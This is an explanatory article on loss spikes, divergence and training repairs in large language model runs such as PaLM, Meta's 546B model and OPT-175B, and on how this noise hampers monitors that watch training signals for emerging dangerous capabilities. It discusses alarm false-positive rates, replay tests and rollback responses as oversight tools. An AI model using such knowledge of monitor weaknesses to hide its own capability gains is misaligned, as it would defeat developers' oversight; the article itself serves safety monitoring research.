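# Loss spikes and training instability as noise in warnings of new AI capabilities

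## What a loss curve shows and what a monitor looks for in it

A loss spike is a sudden rise in a neural network's error during training. Large language models, the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting text, and developers plot the average error of those predictions, called the loss, throughout training. The loss falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, often for weeks. In many large runs, it also jumps and comes back down, or climbs and stays high, or engineers stop the run, change a setting and restart from a saved copy. These disruptions are noise for researchers who want to use the curve, along with other measurements from inside the run, to look for signs that the model is gaining an ability it lacked a few days earlier.

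People disagree on whether a developer would know in advance that its next system will cross a dangerous threshold, in hacking for example. Signals inside the training run are one proposed source of warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) argues that a monitor can predict, run by run, when an ability will appear, though its evidence comes from small models and from abilities whose internal mechanism researchers already understand. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is less confident about what anyone can know beforehand. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposes the loss as a common measure for safety standards, but he also writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the company's models would gain their recent abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at the loss where they did. He proposes common limits that developers would promise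 not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing of the abilities that still lower losses will bring that "we may not be testing for them today". Howe's method needs a named ability to look for, so it does not address Pachocki's worry about abilities nobody has named.

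### How a run produces the curve

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and the loss on a text of N tokens is the average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

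A model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gave it a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, which is roughly where an untrained model with a vocabulary of that size begins. Perplexity, the term OpenAI uses, is the exponential of L, so log-perplexity is the same as the loss.

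Training changes the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. At each step, the program draws a batch of text, measures the loss on it and computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would move if each weight changed slightly. The optimizer then uses the gradient to update all the weights at once. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set the size of its updates. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2026) traces some spikes to a fault in those averages.

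Each point on a training curve averages over a large batch of tokens. The model in *BioMatrix* (2026), which learns from biological sequences and molecular structures as well as ordinary language, processed about 8.4 million tokens per step, the length of several dozen novels, and trained on 304.4 billion tokens in about 36,400 steps.

The learning rate scales the size of each update. It normally climbs from near zero to a peak during an opening period called the warmup, and many developers then lower it gradually for the rest of the run. *K2-Horizon* (2026) instead held it at its peak to the end in all but one of its pre-training runs. Anyone reading a loss curve needs to know this schedule, because a cut in the learning rate usually lowers the loss quickly, and such a drop is not by itself a sign of a new ability.

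The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's state from which training can resume. A restart resumes from the latest checkpoint, while a rollback returns to an earlier one and discards more steps. Engineers call a discarded stretch an erased branch, and the chain of segments that led to the final model is the accepted trajectory. A plot of only the accepted trajectory omits the episodes bad enough that someone went back to a checkpoint.

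Engineers usually record held-out loss and the gradient norm alongside the training loss. Held-out loss is the same quantity on text that the model never trains on, and engineers typically measure it much less often. The gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient at a step, and they often log it as a sign of instability.

### What instability looks like

*K2-Horizon* describes loss spikes as "sharp, transient jumps" in an otherwise smooth decline. The loss curve after a jump varies a good deal. Stas Bekman, an engineer who helped train BLOOM-176B (an open language model with 176 billion parameters) and IDEFICS-80B (a model for images and text), has collected plots of training loss. In *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, Bekman and Foreman (2024) sort them by how the loss recovers and say that their explanations are more often than not "educated guesses".

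The loss recovers quickly from many spikes. A 13-billion-parameter experiment that preceded BLOOM had plenty of spikes, some of them huge, and each time the loss soon returned to its previous level. BLOOM-176B had only one spike and recovered in 200 steps, which Bekman and Foreman count as an almost perfect training. Their example of slow recovery comes from IDEFICS-80B, which also had a spike from which the loss never fully came down. In one attempt at a 104-billion-parameter model, the loss spiked, came partway back down, and then started to diverge, meaning that it rose and would not return unless somebody intervened. In other attempts at the 104B model, the loss diverged with no spike beforehand, and after each restart the model made a bit of progress before the loss diverged again.

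The 104B failures had dull causes, as far as anyone could tell. In *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (2024), Bekman and Foreman recall that the runs could not get past the first few thousand steps while the random starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, the default in the team's software. The team ended up with 0.00482. For BLOOM it also switched to a different number format and used much cleaner data. Nothing in that list concerns what the model could do. (The causes of spikes in later and larger runs are less clear, and the section on PaLM takes them up.)

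IDEFICS-80B was trained on two kinds of data at once, and the team plotted the loss for each. Sometimes both curves spiked together and sometimes only one did. A monitor that saw only the average loss could not have told these cases apart. The difference matters because a disturbance in only one curve might also occur if the model were learning something specific to that kind of data.

A tall loss spike can come from very little of the text. According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), a small subset of tokens reaches losses above 100 during a fast spike and accounts for most of its height. In a model with 162 million parameters, leaving out as little as 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes, though the model then learned less well overall. If 0.2% of tokens each have a loss of 100, they add 0.2 to the average. That is more than the difference between OpenAI's finished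 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, which had losses of about 0.99 and 0.91 on the company's own held-out text. The data differ, so the comparison is only one of scale.

BioMatrix reports that after fast spikes, its training loss returned to its earlier path within a small number of steps, without intervention. Checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike had essentially the same loss on held-out text. This is reassuring, but it is one project, and held-out loss is an average, so it could hide damage to a narrow skill, or a gain in one.

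A team can miss some of these shapes if it measures too rarely. Google warns in *How can optimization failures be debugged and mitigated?* that some models become unstable very early, recover, and then train slowly but stably, and that common evaluation schedules miss the early instability. It suggests checking for this with a short run of about 500 steps at twice the best known learning rate, evaluating at every step.

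### What a gain in ability could look like

A capability transition is a gain in what a model can do that is concentrated in a short stretch of training. It has no single shape on the loss curve.

The most obvious candidate is a lasting drop in the loss. During a hardware test, Bekman trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch with a tiny batch of 8 samples. After a long period of much slower improvement, the loss fell from 4 to 2.5 within 480 samples, or 60 steps. A colleague called it the grokking moment, but the term strictly means a late jump in performance on unseen examples, long after the model has mastered its training examples. Bekman and Foreman report no test of what the model could newly do. They add that such dramatic improvements are unusual with much larger batches, which large runs use.

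The loss can also start falling faster after a long slow stretch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes theoretical work on very simple networks in which this happens repeatedly. Training moves slowly through one nearly flat region, speeds up, and slows again at the next. How far this applies to real language models is unsettled.

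A loss curve can also show a brief bump, as it did when induction heads formed in the models that Barez and colleagues discuss. Induction heads are components that let a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. They formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, when the model's use of earlier context improved sharply and the training loss showed a small bump. "Bump" here means a local peak in the derivative of the loss, a short departure from the smooth decline during which the loss itself need not rise.

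Barez and colleagues write that most transitions are too small to find this way, and that a flat derivative is no evidence that none took place. They reason that a model may learn many separate skills abruptly, but at different times and on patterns of very different frequency, so that their combined effect on the loss looks smooth. For example, if a new skill matters for one token in ten thousand and cuts the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss falls by 0.0002. That is a thousandth of the 0.2 that a handful of outlier tokens added in the example above.

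### Telling the two apart, and counting the errors

A spike is a temporary rise in the loss, while most learning lowers the loss permanently. Anyone who can see the whole curve should not mistake a clean, fast spike for a new ability, and an alarm triggered only by lasting drops would not have gone off for BLOOM's one spike.

The second half of every spike is a steep fall, and a program that compares the current loss with the loss 100 steps earlier will register it as rapid improvement. A slow recovery can also look like quick learning, and a restart at a lower learning rate produces a drop that lasts. An alarm sensitive enough to catch something like the induction-head bump must react to small, brief irregularities, and an unstable run has many of them. Waiting for the curve to settle would resolve much of this ambiguity, but the warning would come later.

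An alarm can be right or wrong in two ways each.

| | A capability transition takes place | No capability transition takes place |
|---|---|---|
| **The alarm goes off** | Correct warning, if it comes before the transition | False alarm |
| **The alarm stays silent** | Missed signal | Correct silence |

Howe defines an alarm's lead as the time of the event minus the time of the alarm, and an alarm that comes after the event scores zero. Among 30 small models that differed only in their random starting point, the best rule based on training loss was as good as a rule based on an internal precursor at ranking the runs by when the ability would arrive. But its median lead was 50 steps, which leaves little time to see whether a spike passes, while the precursor rule's was 975 steps.

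Howe counts errors by run. Among runs that never develop the ability, the false-alarm rate is the share that set off the alarm. Howe had to create these runs by removing from the data the repetition that the ability depends on, or by using a network too shallow to support it. A developer with one enormous run has no such comparison. It would have to divide the run into stretches and check each one for a transition. A spike that trips the alarm would then count as a false alarm unless a transition occurred in the same stretch.

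Nor does a low false-alarm rate mean that most alarms are right. Take 1,000 stretches of which 5 contain a transition. An alarm that goes off in 5% of the others produces about 50 false alarms, against 5 correct ones at the very best. (What the rates might be for real runs is the subject of a later section.)

Whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm depends on the response the alarm triggers. Barez and colleagues describe an argument for tolerating false alarms when predicting whether a model will memorise a particular text, because a miss means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a trial run that uses little compute. A false alarm is more serious on a large run, because the response they outline for a breach of agreed limits includes rolling back to a checkpoint from before the breach and resuming under changed settings. Engineers already do something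 close to this after a bad spike, but Barez and colleagues note that no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale.

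## PaLM and Meta's 546-billion-parameter model: spikes that did not return when the data was replayed

Google's engineers returned to earlier checkpoints many times while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that the company described in 2022. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, describe the routine. When the loss spiked, the engineers went back to a checkpoint roughly 100 steps before the start of the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, so that the model no longer saw the text it had read just before the spike and during it. The spike did not come back. They later fed the skipped batches to the model after all, and again saw no spike. (Sharan Narang is an author of both the PaLM paper and this one, so the description is not entirely second-hand.)

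Molybog and colleagues conclude that the spikes required both a particular batch of data and a particular state of the run, meaning the weights and the optimizer's running averages at that moment. This matters when looking for new abilities, because a gain that the model was about to make anyway should still appear after a change of data.

Descriptions of PaLM differ on the number of spikes. Molybog and colleagues report "dozens", Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *ZClip*, report more than 20, and *COPUS* (2026) reports roughly 20. All three could be true of a run with two dozen spikes. More importantly, the descriptions differ on what happened in the replays. According to Kumar and colleagues, replaying the batch that triggered a spike "did not consistently reproduce the issue", so the spike may have returned in some replays.

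### Meta's attempt to reproduce the spikes

Molybog and colleagues at Meta set out to reproduce the problem with different hardware, code and data. They trained four models with AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

| Parameters | Layers | Samples per batch | Learning rate | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32 | 2,048 | about 0.0001 | No explosive divergence |
| 30 billion | 36 | 8,192 | about 0.0001 | No explosive divergence |
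| 65 billion | 80 | 8,192 | about 0.00006 | Moderate |
| 546 billion | 108 | 65,536 | about 0.00002 | Prominent spikes |

Meta's 546-billion-parameter model recovered from most of its spikes without help, within about a dozen steps. After others, the team had to skip batches, as Google had done. The loss curve Meta published for the whole run omits the spikes that required skipping, so an estimate of the noise in large runs based on that curve would include only the milder ones.

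Depth, width and batch size all grew between the smallest model and the largest, so four runs cannot show which of them caused the instability. The 30B and 65B models are the closest to a controlled comparison, because they had the same width and batch size. The 65B model had more than twice as many layers, and only it was unstable, even though its lower learning rate should have made it more stable. The team repeated the 65B experiment with different code and a dataset similar to the one behind Meta's LLaMA models, and saw no significant difference.

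A developer who measured an alarm's false-alarm rate on a model like the 7B one would therefore miss a kind of noise that appears at full scale. Small models do spike under some settings. In *Spike No More* (Takase, Kiyono and colleagues, 2023), a 1.7-billion-parameter model spiked early in training, and its loss exploded at about 13,000 steps. But Molybog and colleagues warn that spikes produced at small scale need not have the same causes or fixes as those in large runs.

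### How Adam could set off a chain reaction

Adam gives each weight its own step size. Apart from a correction that matters only at the start of training, it makes these calculations for every weight at step t:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$u_t = \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, u_t$$

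Here θ is the weight, g is its gradient and η is the learning rate. m is a running average of recent gradients, and v, the second-moment estimate, is a running average of their squares. With Meta's settings of 0.9 for β₁ and 0.95 for β₂, m mostly reflects about the last ten steps and v about the last twenty. Dividing by the square root of v cancels the scale of the gradient, so a weight with tiny gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. The constant ε, which Meta set to 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero and normally has no other effect.

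In the 546B model it had a large effect, because four layers received gradients with a norm well below 10⁻⁸. Molybog and colleagues propose that a spike then develops as follows:

1. In healthy training, the updates across a layer's weights form a bell curve, and the gradient at one step has little correlation with the gradient at the next.
2. In some layers, mostly early ones that have already learned useful features, the gradients shrink far below ε. The averages m and v shrink with them, ε dominates the denominator, and the layer almost stops moving.
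3. Since the layer's weights hardly change, and a very large batch averages out most of the differences between texts, the layer receives nearly the same gradient at every step.
4. With a constant gradient, m/√v is close to +1 or −1 for every weight, however small the gradient. The bell curve for this ratio splits into two humps. The loss does not react, because ε still holds the actual updates near zero.
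5. The rest of the model keeps changing. Eventually a batch arrives that calls for a revision of the early features, and the layer's gradient jumps above ε. All the weights in the layer now make large moves at once.
6. The loss rises, the next gradient is larger still, and a chain reaction follows.
7. The gradients swing so widely that they lose their correlation, the bell curve returns and training becomes healthy again. If the affected layers are a small part of the model, the loss falls back quickly. Sometimes it does not come back.

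The release can be abrupt. For example, if a weight's gradient has long been 10⁻¹⁰, its update u is about 0.01. If the gradient then jumps to 10⁻⁷, u rises to about 0.31 on that step, roughly thirty times its previous size, and would approach 0.9 if the gradient stayed there.

The mathematics behind the chain reaction is less convincing than the explanation itself. When every weight moves by the same amount, the update keeps the sign of each gradient and discards its size. Molybog and colleagues argue that in a layer with very many weights, such an update is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it does little to reduce the loss. But if the gradients follow a bell curve, the cosine of the angle between the two is √(2/π), or about 0.8, however many weights there are. The cosine is near zero only when a few weights hold nearly all of the gradient. They also argue that the largest safe learning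 rate shrinks in proportion to the number of weights, but they model the curvature of the loss with a random matrix, which gives only a rough guide.

Their measurements are better evidence. Around two spikes in the 546B model, the gradients in the early layers rose sharply one step before the loss did and fell only after it had recovered. The team found layers with two-humped distributions in its unstable runs but none in the 7B and 30B models. But the humps sometimes merged and split again without any prominent spike. The first layer's distributions also looked much the same at step 150,000, just after the loss had recovered from one spike, and at step 150,250, when another was starting. So the distributions do not show whether a spike is under way. The theory also does not explain why the loss recovers from some spikes and stays high after others.

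Meta's team also did not train a comparable model without Adam, though it says this test would be needed to confirm that Adam caused the spikes. PaLM used a modified version of Adafactor, a related optimizer.

The theory does fit what happened when Google replayed PaLM's data. Skipping the batches removed the one that would have started the reaction. If the distribution in the vulnerable layers had returned to a bell curve by the time Google used that batch again, the batch could raise the gradient without starting the reaction. The theory also implies that skipping should work less well later in training, as the gradients in more layers fall below ε, and Molybog and colleagues report this pattern. On much smaller models, *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* found that skipping the triggering batches and restoring an earlier optimizer state only postponed the next spikes.

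### A running average that lags behind

Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, put the blame on v. If a weight's gradients have been small for a long time, v is small too. When a much larger gradient arrives, v still mostly reflects the old ones, so Adam divides by too small a number and makes too large an update. They call this the "stuck-in-the-past" scenario, and they detect it by comparing each squared gradient with its running average across all the weights in a layer:

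$$\mathrm{RMS}_t = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\,g_t^2 / v_t\,\right]}$$

The RMS stays near 1 while v keeps up with the squared gradients and rises well above 1 when v lags behind them. Because v includes the newest squared gradient with a weight of 1 − β₂, the RMS cannot exceed 1/√(1 − β₂). That limit is about 32 when β₂ is 0.999, the PyTorch default, and about 4.5 when β₂ is 0.95, the value Meta used.

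Wortsman and colleagues tested the idea in 20,000-step training runs of CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. The spikes became worse with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates. They disappeared when the team lowered β₂, though lowering it too far slowed learning. The team counted an RMS spike whenever the RMS value reached 2.3 in the layer that first processes the image, and a loss spike whenever the loss repeatedly exceeded its running average by 3.2 standard deviations within ten steps. In ViT-Huge, a model with about a billion parameters, 14 of the 15 loss spikes came 1 to 8 steps after an RMS spike. In the smaller ViT-Large, 13 of 15 did. They estimated the probability of such a match by chance at about 1% or less. When they repeated the ViT-Huge analysis on a layer in the middle of the network, none of the loss spikes followed an RMS spike.

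These figures are impressive, although the team chose its thresholds by checking that they picked out what looked like spikes. The ViT-Huge runs also had 76 RMS spikes, most of which did not precede a loss spike. The counting rule merges RMS spikes within ten steps of each other, so each loss spike can match only one RMS spike, and at least 62 of the 76 were not followed by a loss spike within eight steps. An alarm based on RMS spikes would have caught 93% of the loss spikes, but less than one in five of its warnings would have been correct.

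Both theories start with small gradients in the early layers followed by a sudden large one, but they disagree about why Adam reacts so badly. Meta's experiment is some evidence that lag isn't the whole explanation. In PaLM, β₂ rose towards 1 during training, so v averaged over more and more past steps, whereas Meta kept β₂ at 0.95. If lag were the only cause, Meta's model should have been much more stable, yet Molybog and colleagues say that dropping this and other features of PaLM's optimizer did not critically change the instability.

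Two results also directly support the lag explanation. In the CLIP experiments, the spikes went away when Wortsman and colleagues reduced the learning rate in proportion to the RMS whenever the RMS rose above 1. *COPUS* reports spikes when the training program increased the batch size and raised the learning rate to match. It attributes them to v, which still reflected the previous scale of the gradients for a few steps.

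Other findings fit neither theory well. Molybog and colleagues expect smaller batches to produce fewer spikes, and Wortsman and colleagues observed this. But in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), spikes came earlier when the batches were smaller, and the developers could not trace them to particular training data. Takase and colleagues assume that sudden growth of the gradient norm causes spikes, and they prevented spikes by making the numbers that represent each token larger at the start of training. Other researchers trace some spikes to growth in the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities (see the section on Marin 32B). Several mechanisms probably produce the same shape on the loss curve, so no single internal measurement will identify every spike.

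An RMS spike does not rule out learning either. The average v falls behind whenever the gradients change suddenly, which might also happen when a model starts to acquire a skill.

### The replay test

Google's engineers skipped and replayed data to get PaLM past its spikes. The same procedure could help show whether an odd feature of a loss curve reflects learning. If training continues from an earlier checkpoint on different data, a feature that reflects learning should recur, because the model is still about to learn the same thing, while one caused by a chance combination of batch and optimizer state should not. Training on the skipped data later would also test whether the data alone was the cause.

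| From the earlier checkpoint, on other data | When the model later reads the skipped data | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The event recurs | Either result | Learning, or a run that was already unstable at the checkpoint |
| The event does not recur | It recurs | Something in the data |
| The event does not recur | It does not recur | An accident of batch and optimizer state, as with PaLM |

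Data alone can disturb the loss curve. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model, traces two early spikes to text with very little variety, such as a single token repeated throughout the sequence. It also reports 16 sudden dips in the loss per training phase, because duplicate texts sat at about the same position in each of the 16 parts of the phase's data. A monitor looking for rapid improvement could easily have flagged these dips as learning, though they would not have appeared in the loss on other data.

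Data and accident are harder to separate as causes than the table suggests. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes another language model, reports that the batches where spikes occurred often contained long repeated phrases. Yet the same phrase could set off a spike when the data came in one order but not after reshuffling, or in a larger model but not a smaller one. A replay without a spike therefore shows that the data was not enough by itself to cause one, but the data may still have contributed.

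The test assumes that a learning event depends on what the model has already learned and hardly at all on the exact text it trains on next. This is reasonable for a skill with examples throughout the dataset. But if the skipped batches contained most of the examples of something rare, skipping them could prevent a real gain.

Researchers also need to watch the replay well past the step where the original spike occurred. Howe's small models gained the same ability at different steps, so a learning event may recur later than it first appeared. Induction heads took about 2.5 billion tokens to form, or about 300 steps at the batch size used in *BioMatrix*. Someone who stops watching just after the replay passes the old spike could miss an event of that length.

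A spike that recurs on replay does not by itself prove that the model has learned anything. In *K2-Horizon*, one spike kept recurring until engineers rolled back to an earlier checkpoint. This is unsurprising under Molybog and colleagues' theory, because a layer can be vulnerable long before a batch triggers a spike, and nobody knows in advance how far back a healthy checkpoint is.

Even when the replay is smooth, the model might gain the same skill on both branches and show a spike on only one. To find out, a developer would have to test checkpoints from both branches for that skill, which requires knowing what to test for. The PaLM result is good evidence that the spikes were not necessary stages in the model's learning, but because it concerns only the loss, it does not establish what the model learned during them.

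Choices about which spikes to replay also limit the evidence. In *K2-V2* (2025), the developers let training continue through narrow spikes and rolled back wide ones that crossed a threshold, because wide spikes sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tests. Under such a policy, nobody replays the small, brief irregularities that most resemble the induction-head bump.

The main drawback of replay tests is the computing time they take. In PaLM's version, a test goes back 100 steps and trains for a few hundred more on other data. A developer who continues from the new branch loses only the discarded steps, but for one who keeps the original branch, the whole replay is extra work. At 500 steps per test, checking the 50 false alarms in the earlier example would take 25,000 steps, more than two thirds of the BioMatrix run. Dealing with spikes already takes a lot of time and energy without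 such tests. Kumar and colleagues cite a 65-billion-parameter model for which it took an additional 30 days and 129.3 megawatt-hours.

A replay also needs a checkpoint from shortly before the spike. The K2-Horizon team saved one about every 250 steps and deleted most of the older ones over time, so anyone who decided late to investigate might have no suitable checkpoint.

Some partial checks take less compute. The held-out comparison for BioMatrix required no retraining. The model's developers thought that occasional batches with large gradients were the most likely trigger, given the mixture of text and biological data, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of a batch from that of the optimizer's state. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, describes something closer to a replay. When the training program detects a spike, it skips the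 update and scatters the affected data at random among later batches. Logging how often the returned data set off another spike would fill in the second column of the table with almost no extra compute. It could not fill in the first, because the run never goes back to an earlier checkpoint.

Even the full test produces a result hundreds of steps after the event, so it can help a developer decide whether an alarm was justified but cannot provide early warning.

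## OPT-175B: a loss curve shaped by repairs

Google's engineers got PaLM past its loss spikes by changing the data it trained on next, while the Meta engineers who trained OPT-175B in late 2021 more often changed the run's settings. Meta designed this 175-billion-parameter language model to roughly match GPT-3. Its loss diverged repeatedly, and the engineers usually responded by lowering the learning rate and resuming from an earlier checkpoint. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that these changes had "clear effects on validation perplexity", so they altered the held-out loss as well. Most spikes are temporary, but a repair like this can lower the loss permanently, and someone monitoring the curve could mistake that drop for a sign of a new ability.

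### Hardware failures

Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, described the project at a workshop, and Teague (2022) published unofficial minutes in *Has It Trained Yet?*. Five engineers had about a thousand GPUs for three months. The engineers had never done large-scale pre-training before, according to *Scaling Up LLM Pretraining*, lecture slides by Ippolito and Xiong (2024). The team made about ten false starts in the first month. They later abandoned an eleventh run, and the twelfth led to the final model after many more stops and restarts.

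Training OPT-175B needed about 33 days of computation but took 56 days by Zhang's count and 63 by the calendar. From these figures, the reference page *OPT-175B* estimates that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

Hardware failures account for part of the gap. The team trained on 992 GPUs, and over about two months these failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 machines. From the difference between the number of machines replaced and the number of manual restarts, Zhang and colleagues estimate that there were also 70 or more automatic restarts.

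Meta published the team's 114-page logbook, which Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* lists among the notes to be released. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quote two entries typical of a hardware failure: "Node down - requeue for 12.52a" and "Node failure at ~1950 steps". A node is one machine in the cluster, and 12.52a appears to be the label of a segment of the twelfth run. Neither entry suggests that anything was wrong with the model.

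Such a restart should barely affect the loss. If the program restores the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data, the model repeats the lost steps on the same text, and the new loss curve lies on top of the old one. The course notes recommend testing for this before a long run, because a faulty restart can reset the optimizer or the data order. The loss might then jump, or it might dip because the model is training again on text it has already seen.

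Hardware restarts were too frequent for a monitor to ignore the readings after each one. At about 2 million tokens per step, OPT-175B's planned 300 billion tokens come to about 150,000 steps, so 105 restarts average roughly one every 1,400 steps. Ignoring 500 steps of readings after each restart would discard about a third of the run, with little benefit.

### Two signs of divergence

Zhang and colleagues noticed that divergences, a separate problem, tended to coincide with trouble in the loss scalar and in the size of the last layer's activations.

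The team needed the loss scalar because it kept the model's weights in a 16-bit number format called FP16. The blog post *Lessons from OPT logbook* explains that FP16 covers a narrow range of exponents, and gradients are often too small for it to represent, so they become zero. The program therefore multiplies the loss by a large factor, the loss scalar, before computing the gradients. This enlarges every gradient by the same factor, which the program divides out before updating the weights.

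In the usual scheme, if a gradient is too large for the format, the program skips that update and lowers the factor, typically by half. After a long stretch without such an overflow, it raises the factor again. A factor that keeps falling therefore indicates repeated overflows and skipped updates. From a starting value of 65,536, it takes 16 halvings to reach 1. Below 1, the program shrinks gradients it was supposed to enlarge, so it loses more of the small ones.

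Activations are the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. The team tracked the overall size of the final layer's activations and saw it spike when the loss diverged. Large activations push numbers towards the top of FP16's range, which may be why the two signs tended to appear together.

The engineers used both signs to decide how far to roll back. They looked for a checkpoint where the loss scalar was still at least 1.0 and after which the activations would shrink instead of growing without limit. They could confirm the second condition only by resuming training and watching the activations. This rule favoured segments that turned out to be stable. If the model had learned something that made its activations grow for a while, the rule would have counted against keeping it.

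According to Teague's minutes, trouble with the loss scalar often preceded the instabilities, so it might have served as an early warning of divergence. Neither the minutes nor the paper reports how often the scalar fell without a divergence, the kind of count that made the RMS alarm look so poor in the CLIP experiments. The scalar has also become less useful as a warning because BF16, another 16-bit format, has the same range as 32-bit numbers and generally makes a loss scalar unnecessary. Ippolito and Xiong call BF16 the preferred format on the type of GPU that Meta used, and according to Teague, the OPT team had overlooked it.

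### The repairs

The team planned to raise the learning rate to 0.00012 over the first 2,000 steps and then lower it linearly to a tenth of that, but they made a number of unplanned changes during training. According to the course notes, they sometimes lowered the rate merely because the loss looked risky. The planned peak was higher than for Meta's 13-, 30- and 66-billion-parameter models, which could have made cuts more likely, although Teague reports that the 66B model was even more unstable at its lower rate.

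Early in the run, the team also lowered the ceiling for gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.3, and found that this made training more stable. Clipping scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds the ceiling, keeping its direction. This repair is less likely than a cut in the learning rate to produce a lasting drop in the loss. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradients, so shrinking all of them equally would change its updates very little. A lower ceiling mainly limits the occasional gradient that is much larger than its neighbours.

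The team briefly replaced AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts the current gradient times the learning rate from the weights and keeps no running averages. Progress soon stalled, and the team went back to AdamW. If they had kept the SGD segment in the accepted trajectory, the loss curve would have shown a flat stretch followed by faster improvement, much like the pattern Barez and colleagues describe in simple networks.

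Resetting the loss scalar rescued some diverging runs but not others, which is some evidence that the scalar was occasionally part of the problem and at other times only a symptom.

Finally, the team switched to a newer version of Megatron, the software it used to split the model across GPUs. The new version sped up training and "reduced pressure on activation norms". Because a software upgrade shifted a measurement inside the model, monitoring such measurements instead of the loss may not avoid the loss's ambiguities.

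### Why a lower learning rate lowers the loss

Suppose that the loss near its minimum is a parabola in a single weight θ, with curvature h. Each gradient contains a random error ξ with variance σ², because a batch is only a sample of the data. With plain SGD and a learning rate of η, the weight moves like this:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(h\theta_t + \xi_t)$$

The errors keep knocking the weight off the minimum, so it never settles there. Once the jitter has reached a steady level, it raises the average loss above the minimum by

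$$E = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2\,(2-\eta h)}$$

When ηh is far below 2, E is about ησ²/4, so halving the learning rate halves E. If jitter was adding 0.04 to the loss, for example, the cut lowers the loss by 0.02 without the model learning anything new. That is a hundred times the 0.0002 drop from the rare skill in the earlier example.

The formula also shows why the repair works. As ηh approaches 2, E grows without limit, and beyond 2 every step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so the loss diverges. A lower rate brings the run back from this edge, and the drop is especially large if the run was close to it. At ηh = 1.9, halving the rate divides E by 21. (A real model has billions of weights, its loss is not a parabola, and Adam rescales the gradients, so the numbers are only illustrative. But in this simple picture the jitter still shrinks with the learning rate under Adam.)

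A lower learning rate slows progress where the loss slopes gently and the weights still have a long way to go. Zachary Nado of Google also said at the same workshop that a low rate helps stability but slows training. After a cut, the loss should therefore fall quickly, then improve more slowly than it would have at the old rate. A newly learned skill can produce much the same curve, because the loss falls quickly while the model acquires the skill and then flattens.

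Smoothing the curve does not help either, because it shrinks brief spikes but not lasting drops. A spike that raises the loss by 1 for 12 steps adds only 0.012 to an average over 1,000 steps and would barely move the median, while a lasting drop of 0.02 still lowers both by 0.02. Measuring the loss on held-out text does not solve the problem, because the OPT team's cuts changed that loss too.

An alarm that goes off after such a cut may not be entirely false. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2023) examines checkpoints of OPT models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and finds that perplexity strongly predicts their performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks. A model whose loss has just dropped may therefore answer somewhat more questions correctly. But that correlation spans many checkpoints and model sizes, and it may not hold over the few hundred steps after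 a cut. Any gain would also probably be small and spread across many tasks, as the weights settle around what the model has already learned, whereas a developer worried about hacking would be looking for a specific new ability.

### Can a monitor simply exclude the repairs?

The developer knows about every repair because its own engineers made it. The program can record the learning rate at each step, and the OPT team also kept a logbook. A monitor with these records could prevent many false alarms by ignoring the loss for a while after each change, then using the new level as its baseline. A monitor without access to the log would work far less well because, according to the course notes, curves alone do not explain why someone changed a setting or stopped a run.

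However, the log has to be complete, and engineers can record only what they know. The OPT team wasted some early runs because of a bug in the code that split the model across GPUs, which they discovered only afterwards. Manual entries can also be vague about timing, such as "~1950 steps" for one failure. Any careful log would include the Megatron upgrade, but someone would have to realise that it could affect the measurement the monitor was using.

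It is also hard to say how long to ignore the loss curve. In the parabola example, the jitter takes roughly 1/(2ηh) steps to settle, which is short where the curvature is high and very long where it is low, so no single waiting period suits the whole model. Even after the wait, the loss is falling at a different rate than before, so the old trend is no longer a fair comparison.

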